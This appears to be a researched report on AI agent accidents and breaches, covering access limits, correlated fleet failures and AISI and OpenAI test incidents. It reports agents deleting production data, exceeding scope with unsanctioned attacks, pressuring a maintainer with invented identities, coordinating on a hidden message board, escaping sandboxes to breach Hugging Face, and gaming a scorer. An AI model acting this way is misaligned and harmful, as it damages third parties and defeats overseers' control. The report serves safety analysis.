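| Separate backups | They saved the data, but only after the weekend | Little change, since the reports mention no lost data | No change |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion the same afternoon | A shorter outage, if the delay covered servers as well as data | No change, since nobody deleted anything |
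| Independent approval | A second person would have seen a request to delete a live disk | A colleague would have seen the plan before it ran | A second maintainer could have refused the release, if npm itself required the approval |

Delayed deletion would have helped PocketOS the most for the least effort. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, and Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its website, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

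A delay before deletion becomes permanent can't reverse a data leak, and it prevents data loss only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Replit (2025) introduced a seven-day period for deleted databases, which covers a weekend. The credential used to delete the data must not also allow the delay to be cut short, or an agent trying to free up space may cut it short next.

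Short-lived credentials deal with forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS. In the scheme OpenAI describes, the system creates a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person who requested the task. The agent's software exchanges it for a narrower credential that works for one resource and soon expires, and a separate credential manager can keep the secret out of the text the model reads. Cline's experience supports automatic expiry, because the company replaced its credentials twice by hand and still left a working one. If the token was stolen between 31 January and 3 February, when Snyk records suspicious failures in the nightly job, it remained usable for about two weeks. A credential that lasts an hour gives a thief far less time, although it doesn't stop an attacker, or a mistaken agent, who acts within that hour.

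OpenAI advises companies to check authorisation at the resource an action affects, which for Cline is the npm registry. The person who published the altered Cline package had a valid token for that registry and did not need to go through Cline's own release process, so even a strict approval rule within that process would not have stopped them.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He first suggests having the user type the volume's name. This would catch a person who has clicked on the wrong disk, but an agent can put the name in its next request. His other suggestions, such as a text message or an email, would work better as long as the agent cannot access the phone or mailbox.

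All of this takes time, and approval takes the most. Amazon responded to the December outage by making peer review mandatory for production access. Quinn objects that this depends on the people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands. Reviewers also become less attentive as requests pile up, so a company does best to reserve peer review for the few actions it cannot undo.

The two actions that Anthropic's classifier stopped would have needed different limits. If Claude's credential had covered only the user's own jobs, a mass deletion could not have affected anyone else's. Training programs usually save their progress at intervals, which would also have limited the loss to the work since the last save. Backups and delays would not have helped with the billing request, because Claude was granting access rather than deleting anything. A cap on the roles a credential can grant would help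 there, because the cloud platform would refuse to create an administrator even if the agent requested one.

### The dispute over whether agents pose a new access problem

Amazon argues that these failures are nothing new. In its view, a person or program used a credential that allowed too much, and the remedy is to fix the credential. Much of the evidence supports this view. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API treated the agent's request the same way it would have treated one from a person's command line or an automated script. All five limits in the table are older than AI agents. Ordinary automation can also cause more damage. Engadget reported that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, two months before the Kiro incident, disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo, and that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Even Quinn, who mocks Amazon's rebuttal at length, does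 not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous.

Crane is angry with Cursor, but he calls Railway's failures arguably worse because they are part of its architecture and put all its customers at risk.

The opposing view is that agents differ because they improvise with whatever access they find. Abdelwahab also holds this view, although it is a little awkward for his company, which also wants to say that its API worked as designed. He writes that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. A person also knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things, even if the API treats them alike. People who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.

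One way to test the two views is to imagine a conventional script with the same credentials in place of each agent. At PocketOS, the script would have hit the login problem, printed an error message and stopped, rather than searching unrelated files for another token. At Cline, a script that sorted reports by keyword would not have followed instructions in a stranger's text, so that route into the build system would not have existed. The AWS case is less clear. A script would have rebuilt the environment only if somebody had programmed it to, but an engineer with the same permissions might well have chosen to.

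A human contractor in a hurry could also have found the PocketOS token and used it on the wrong disk. The new factor is a program that looks for ways around obstacles as a person would, but at the speed of software.

The disagreement becomes easier to handle if the chance of an accident is split in two:

P(accident) = P(something attempts the harmful action) × P(its access allows it)

Amazon's argument concerns the second factor, access, which a company can control most reliably. If access never allows the action, it doesn't matter how often an agent attempts it. The argument about improvisation concerns the first factor, how often an agent makes the attempt. For years a company could leave a powerful token in an old file, probably without an accident, because its scripts never looked there and its staff had no reason to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine in ten holds such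 a token, and that someone working on one of those machines misuses it once in a million tasks. Across all machines, that is one accident in ten million tasks. If agents misuse the token once in 10,000 tasks, accidents become a hundred times as common, and the company would have to cut the share of machines with such tokens from one in ten to one in a thousand to return to the original accident rate.

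Human engineers also delete live databases, and none of these accounts compares how often people and agents do so on similar work. Information Age mentions a February 2026 preprint in which researchers at several American universities gave agents access to files and email accounts and reported destructive actions. This confirms that agents can take such actions, but doesn't show how often they do in ordinary use.

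Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a script. An engineer can read a script and permit only the operations it performs, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has a complete list in advance. If the agent's access is too narrow, it will keep getting stuck, and the user will be tempted to widen that access permanently. OpenAI's approach is to start with narrow access and require new permission for each sensitive action, which brings back some of the interruptions that auto-approve was supposed to remove.

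On balance, Amazon is right about the remedy but wrong to contrast "a user access control issue" with "an AI autonomy issue". The December outage required both an overly broad role and an agent that chose to delete the environment. Because an agent may improvise with any credential it can read, a company now has to review all of those credentials, not only the ones it issued to the agent.

As a remedy, Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed tools restrict an agent only while it uses them, so he overstates the protection when he claims that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The PocketOS agent bypassed the protections on Railway's website by calling the API directly, and an agent connected to the new server could do the same if it found an old token on the disk.

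## What changes when many agents run at once

A single agent deleted PocketOS's database, and another took down AWS's Cost Explorer. A company that runs thousands of agents can expect more such accidents simply because it has more agents. The formula for expected harm accounts for this through N, the number of agents. But it doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once, and it leaves out mistakes that one agent passes to another.

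### How many agents are running

Nobody has a reliable count of the world's AI agents. Stein studied public tools partly because little data existed on where and how people deploy agents. It is also unclear what to count, since one request may start a dozen subagents that finish within a minute.

Anthropic has published one of the few direct counts of agents running at once. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month. If those agents made all of the decisions, each running agent averaged about 1,100 a day, roughly eleven times the hypothetical figure in the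 first section's formula. Few other companies are likely to use agents this heavily.

Surveys count companies instead of agents, so a company running 20 agents counts the same as one running 20,000. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more were at least scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22%. Use within any one department was much lower. Across all respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

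Deloitte asked 501 executives a more demanding question, and only about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, according to Inc. Russia. Another 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were testing a small number of agents. The two surveys are compatible, because a company can be scaling agents in one department without coordinating them across the business.

Traffic data show faster growth. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, agents now process about five times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as people do. Agents' token use has grown 14-fold since 6 February 2026, and people's 2.8-fold, according to Inc. Russia. But over 85% of the agents' tokens are stored context that the model rereads at each step, so an agent on a long task can use far more tokens without taking many more actions.

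The number of agents could still rise much further. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory chip shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI processors manufacturers could build, then multiplies by the number of agents each processor could run. Counting each continuously running session as one agent, it estimates capacity for tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Actual numbers could be lower because data centres may open late, and Li and Bye doubt whether there will be enough demand.

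### Rare errors at high volume

Claude made about 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP in early 2026, according to ITmedia, and in Anthropic's February study 0.8% of API calls appeared irreversible. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of the volume:

1,200,000,000 × 0.8% = 9,600,000 irreversible calls a month

If one in 10,000 of those calls is wrong, there are 960 wrong irreversible calls a month, or about 32 a day.

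The two inputs come from different samples. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the API data, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the mix of calls through MCP may be quite different. The error rate is also an assumption. A rate of one in 1,000 would give 9,600 wrong calls, and one in 100,000 would give 96. Some irreversible mistakes are minor, such as most misdirected emails. Checks would also stop some of the calls. If they caught 89%, as auto mode did with the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, about 106 of the 960 would get through.

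High volume also produces errors that testing would almost never find. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in a billion decisions, on average. A single agent making 1,000 decisions a day would take about 2,700 years to do so, while a fleet making a billion decisions a month would do so about once a month. A developer who tested the agent on a million decisions before deployment would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing the problem.

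### Failures that arrive together

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The company will average 10 failures a day. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from that average) is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3, so most days will have between 4 and 16 failures.

Now suppose the agents fail only because of one shared fault, which has a 0.1% chance of appearing each day and makes all 10,000 fail at once. The average is still ten failures a day, but 999 days in 1,000 have none and the other has 10,000.

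Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for a fault that hits everyone, the standard deviation for n agents with failure chance p is:

SD = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
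| 1 | 10 | 316 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two agents would be hard to detect, but across 10,000 agents it makes the standard deviation of the daily total about ten times what it would be if the agents were independent.

The expected harm H is the same in every row if each failure does the same amount of harm. In practice, each failure probably does more harm when many happen at once. If the company's staff can clean up after 20 failures a day, independent failures would overwhelm them on fewer than two days in 1,000. The shared fault would leave them with 500 days of work in one morning. Customers also lose their alternatives. A traveller whose car rental company has lost its bookings can walk to the next company's desk, unless the next company's AI agent has made the same mistake.

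A shared fault is also harder to anticipate. In this example, the company has a 69% chance of going a year without a failure, after which it might reasonably conclude that its agents are extremely reliable.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

One obvious precaution is to use models from several developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

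Models from different developers shared only modestly fewer errors. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on HELM, and seven points more often on Hugging Face's leaderboard. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So a business that buys the two best models on the market may get less protection from shared errors than it expects.

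Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who misread a question also tend to pick the same one. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. A company would still face simultaneous failures, though, if a situation tempted every model into the same mistake. The more serious limitation is that the models were answering quiz questions, not acting through tools. The 60% also can't be used as ρ, because it covers only cases where both models were wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens.

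Kim and colleagues tested a more realistic decision by having 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms each chose one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuitable, and human recruiters would have rejected many of them too, so the gap overstates the effect of using similar models.

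Correlated errors also weaken automated review. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Auto mode has a similar weakness because its classifier is an Anthropic model checking the commands of another Anthropic model. When the classifier mistook a user's words for consent, the agent had probably made the same mistake independently.

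### Shared updates, settings and tools

Many agents run on the same model. Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model would carry over to every agent built on it, and that one bad update could cause correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. Some regulators already monitor how heavily critical organisations depend on a few models.

No failure on that scale has happened yet, but one developer's decision can change how a very large number of agents behave. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, any flaw in the classifier would have affected a great many sessions that same day.

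Agents can share a vulnerability through their tools or the content they read, as well as through their model. A hijacked release of one popular MCP server could expose many companies' agents at once. A prompt injection on a widely read web page could do the same without anyone changing any software.

Two agents with the same model still won't always fail together, because they work on different tasks with different instructions, and the same model can answer the same request differently each time. A fault that appears only when an invoice is in Swiss francs would affect few of a company's agents, but a change that made the model slightly too likely to assume consent could affect nearly all of them, though only when consent was in doubt.

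### Agents that act on other agents' output

Suppose a company gives its invoices to three agents. One reads each invoice and records the supplier's bank details, another schedules payments from those records, and a third compares the payments with the records at the end of the month. If the first agent copies the wrong account number, the second sends money to the wrong account and the third finds that everything matches. None of the three catches the error, because the second and third agents rely on the first agent's records and don't check the invoice.

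How far an error spreads depends on R, the average number of further errors each error causes. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections. When R is below 1, one initial error leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) errors in total, counting itself. That total is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, errors can multiply until someone intervenes or no more agents are left to affect.

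As a hypothetical example, suppose that three agents read each record and each has a 60% chance of repeating an error they find in it. R, the average number of new errors each error causes, is then 1.8. A check that catches half of the bad records before anyone reads them lowers R to 0.9, so each error leads to an average of ten, including the original, instead of spreading without limit. Even a check that misses many errors can greatly limit their spread if it runs between agents. Nobody appears to have published a value of R for a working system.

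Agents can also fail as a group when none of them has made a mistake by its own lights. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide such failures into three kinds:

- *Miscoordination*, when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Two agents might both notice an unpaid invoice and both pay it.
- *Conflict*, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two companies' purchasing agents keep outbidding each other for the same scarce part.
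- *Collusion*, when agents cooperate although they ought to compete. Rival shops' pricing agents could settle on keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. Testing one purchasing agent alone, for example, would not reveal that several of them could start a bidding war.

In February 2025, groups of advanced agents were described as still rare and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. There are more such groups now, but well-documented interactions between agents remain few. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 coordinated through a shared message board, and one relied on another's output by acting on a digital signature it had never checked. The incident came from a cyber evaluation, so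 it is weak evidence of how often this happens between agents doing ordinary work such as processing invoices.

### Overloaded services and markets

Agents that never exchange messages can still affect each other through a shared service. For example, a booking service might be able to answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receive a combined 500 a second from 10,000 agents. If it goes down for a minute, all 10,000 agents will be waiting when it comes back.

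1. All 10,000 agents send their requests at once, which is ten seconds of work for the service.
2. After five seconds the service has answered half of them. The other 5,000 agents give up waiting and send their requests again.
3. The service spends the next five seconds answering the 5,000 abandoned requests, because it can't tell that nobody is waiting for them.
4. By then the repeated requests have also waited five seconds, so the agents abandon those too and send them a third time.

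The service is working again, but 5,000 agents may never get an answer because their repeated attempts keep overloading it. Software engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed, and they usually address it by making each program wait for a random and increasing time before it tries again. The harness can enforce such waits, but agents that improvise may look for another way in, such as the service's public website, and overload that instead.

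Stein suggests that agents able to browse the web and make phone calls could flood government websites or emergency lines meant for people. He also describes "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time and leave a bank short of cash. Similarities between models would make this more likely, because agents with similar training may all respond to the same news by withdrawing. Each withdrawal then gives the remaining agents more reason to withdraw. Hammond and colleagues class such feedback loops as "destabilising dynamics".

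These larger scenarios are still theoretical, and Stein himself writes that the structural risks of agents have mostly not materialised. The flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid heavy automated trading, is a partial precedent. It shows that automated traders can amplify a fall in prices, but those programs followed fixed rules and were not language models, so it doesn't show how likely today's agents are to do the same.

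### How scale can make agents safer

When agents share a model, instructions or a harness, one fault can reach all of them, but so can one correction. A company would have to retrain a thousand employees who had the same bad habit, whereas a developer can correct a thousand agents by changing the shared component once. For example, when Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research's test, users did not have to learn anything new.

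Developers can also use the size of a fleet to limit the damage from bad updates. If a company with 10,000 agents tries each update on 1% of them first, a fault that breaks every updated agent will break only 100. This works only for faults that show up during the trial, so a flaw that appears only at the end of the financial year would pass a trial held months earlier.

Stopping agents is simpler than correcting them. Inc. Russia reports that managers at Cisco, where 32,000 employees have begun working with agents, can switch off any agent that doesn't justify its cost. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. Neither example fully tests an emergency stop, because Cisco's control is for budgets and OpenAI paused training rather than its customers' agents. A company that has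 built its work around agents may also hesitate to stop them all, because doing so would leave customers unserved.

Problems that affect many agents are easier to notice. Suppose people recognise and report only one wrong action in 100. A fault that causes a single wrong action will probably go unreported, or look like a fluke. A fault that causes 960 will produce about ten reports, and the chance of no reports is less than one in 10,000. Somebody still has to receive the reports and see the connection, which is difficult if they come from 900 companies that have no contact with one another.

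Speed can cancel this advantage. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), Arvind Parthasarathi, who heads the incident-response company CYGNVS, says that some AI incidents "go from zero to max in 90 minutes". He gave no data, and his company sells help with such incidents. But at August's rate, Anthropic's internal agents make about two million decisions in 90 minutes, so a fault that takes two hours to notice could already have done most of its damage.

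### What logs can measure

The strongest benefit of scale may be that logs make rare errors measurable. Anthropic's online monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 events, which here means 4.7 million decisions. One agent making 1,000 decisions a day would take almost 13 years to make that many, while Anthropic's fleet takes about three and a half hours. The company can therefore tell within a day whether a new model triggers the monitor more often than the old one.

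A long enough record without errors is also informative. If an error has not occurred in n independent actions, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million actions without a disaster therefore put the rate below about one in a million, as long as someone would have noticed a disaster. This inference is weaker when agents share faults, because actions taken under the same conditions are not independent tests.

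However, Anthropic measured how often its monitor blocks something, not how often agents go wrong. A monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. In Anthropic's first test, auto mode's rate of wrongly blocked actions was 0.4%, far higher than the internal monitor's total block rate. The two systems presumably detect different things, and neither rate gives the true number of errors.

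People also see very little of what the monitors find. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000, reach a person. If the automated reviewers miss the same problems as the agents, the cases that most need a person's attention may not be among the 50.

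Having people read a random sample of actions that no system flagged would help find such blind spots, but only if the errors are fairly common. If they read 1,000 actions and find nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be three million errors a month at a billion decisions a month.

Outsiders can't do this work, because only the companies that run the agents have the logs. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them and that 23 had no third-party testing. Public information was scarcest on safety and on how the agents interact with other systems.

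## How a more capable agent gets further with the same access

Two agents with the same credentials can differ widely in how much harm they can do. An administrator grants access as a fixed list, such as one folder, one database and five tools, but an agent's reach also depends on what it can find, infer and combine once it has that access. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token that was not on any such list.

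Suppose the invoice agent needs a statement from a supplier's customer portal but has no login for it. A weaker model may try the page twice and report that it failed. A more capable one may search the shared drive, find the portal password in an old handover note and log in. It can now read the statement and also change the company's orders, although nobody has altered its permissions.

The chance of an accident depends on whether an agent attempts a harmful action and whether its access allows that action. What a capable agent's access allows depends partly on the model, because an unintended opening matters only if the agent can use it. A more capable model can use more of these openings but makes fewer simple mistakes, so it can raise the average harm (s) in the formula for expected harm while lowering the error rate (e).

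Unintended routes often take several steps, so gains in reliability compound. Increasing an agent's success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing a ten-step route from 11% to 60%.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found a similar pattern in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 85%. On long scenarios with many stages, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. Astra was hardly any better than Sol at evading detection.

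### A simulated network that only the newer models solved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Agents start with a connection to the network but no login, and must gain administrative control of the research division's systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

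A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the test is a poorer measure of whether they could break in from outside. But companies make configuration errors too, and the two Astra models used this one to take complete control of their target.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's usual protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. AISI had also told the agents to break in, so the test measured what they could do, not whether they would exceed their instructions.

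### Unrequested attacks in AISI's tests

In another test, published in September 2026, AISI examined whether agents would go beyond their instructions. It gave them a difficult security challenge in a simulation and turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block hacking. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks targeted simulated software outside the scope of the challenge.

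A completion rate depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed. A model that attempts an attack in every run and succeeds in 30% of them would score the same as one that attempts it in 30% of runs and always succeeds. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two models, so skill alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

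Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the other models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the agents to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside that list. Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, and AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of the results.

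AISI had already seen such behaviour on the live internet. In July it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately on and cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
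| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The runs also influenced one another. The Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions publicly accessible, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's one affected run involved a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed, according to OpenAI (2026). The table therefore gives only a rough comparison of the models.

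AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence on a hard task and to its own choices in setting up the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. The instructions also didn't explain how agents could use the internet. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

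AISI had removed the main barriers for all seven models, and the programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. But five of the seven had no affected runs, when at Mythos 5's rate they would have had about nine between them. The difference probably came from the models' capability, their training or both.

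### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test on OpenAI's own computers, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

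The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in separate sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents through this service, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some had also used flaws in the package service to reach the internet.

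On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them. The next morning it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. Almost all the agents ran on the same model, which makes this an extreme case of correlated failure.

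OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They had administrative access across several clusters of machines within 13 hours of first running code on a single worker. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure too, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

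### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a shortcut that produced the correct string for any task. They held back from using it because they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject a string obtained the wrong way. Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes a search for solutions.

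OpenAI's scorer ran no such check. The agents could have submitted their strings at the start and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face was largely an attempt to get around a safeguard that didn't exist.

The evidence for this motive is good but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read in six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

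About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The report doesn't include how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, so these shares don't show which model's agents were more likely to join. The research model was similar in scale to Sol but had extra training in persistence and in working with other agents. Its agents gained administrative access. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker but failed to get further. This comparison includes only one Sol agent, but it suggests that persistence and cooperation can extend an agent's reach even without a larger model.

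OpenAI identifies several causes. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents given more computing power for reasoning were more likely to join the board. Training had also rewarded agents for exploring places they were not meant to use. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

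People also missed chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. It did not realise until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signals.

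### Other breaches in 2026

Some other breaches that year required much less skill. In a separate test by Irregular, OpenAI's models had to attack a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The target's invented name matched a real web address, and one model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI says the model also found and used credentials for the site, and that Irregular has found no impact beyond the site's own data. A weaker model could probably have done much of this.

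In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security attributes this to a similar mistake that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In such cases, the agent could reach more because of how people set up the test, regardless of the model's ability.

In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists the case among incidents that happened during testing. Without details of the agent's task or how it got in, it is hard to judge how much the model's capability contributed.

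### What carries over to ordinary deployment

These cases don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. Many of the tasks called for hacking, and a model that has spent hours looking for vulnerabilities as instructed may be more likely to look for them in its surroundings. Testers had often switched off safeguards that customers would normally have. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release, and it sometimes had much more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

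In later preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions it uses in its products. It also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. These are OpenAI's own results, and it chose the runs after the incident. A customer who builds a different harness may not get the same protection.

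The agents' response to an impossible task is more likely to carry over. On 8 May, two months before the attack, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it tried and failed to break out through the package service. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't open, and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Neither task was about hacking. Missing files and expired links are common in office work, and few employers would expect an agent to respond by attacking a server.

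That evidence comes from training, so it cannot establish how often a finished product would behave this way, but it shows that the behaviour can occur without a cybersecurity task.

The weaknesses the agents exploited were also ordinary: passwords that people had left in public, a login shared by many users, and services with more access than anyone had noticed. Companies have these problems whether or not they test AI models. An agent working on invoices is much less likely to look for them than one taking a hacking test, but if it did, it would get further the more capable it was.

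Human review also worked outside the laboratory. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's July runs didn't need to know that an AI agent had written it. But AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

### Where newer models have become safer

There is also good evidence that newer models resist some attacks well. In July 2026, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would be below about 0.4% for each model, with 95% confidence. Auto mode has its own defences, so the result can't show how much of the protection came from the model. Real attackers can also keep changing their methods until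 one works.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. In realistic browsing and workplace tests, it was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

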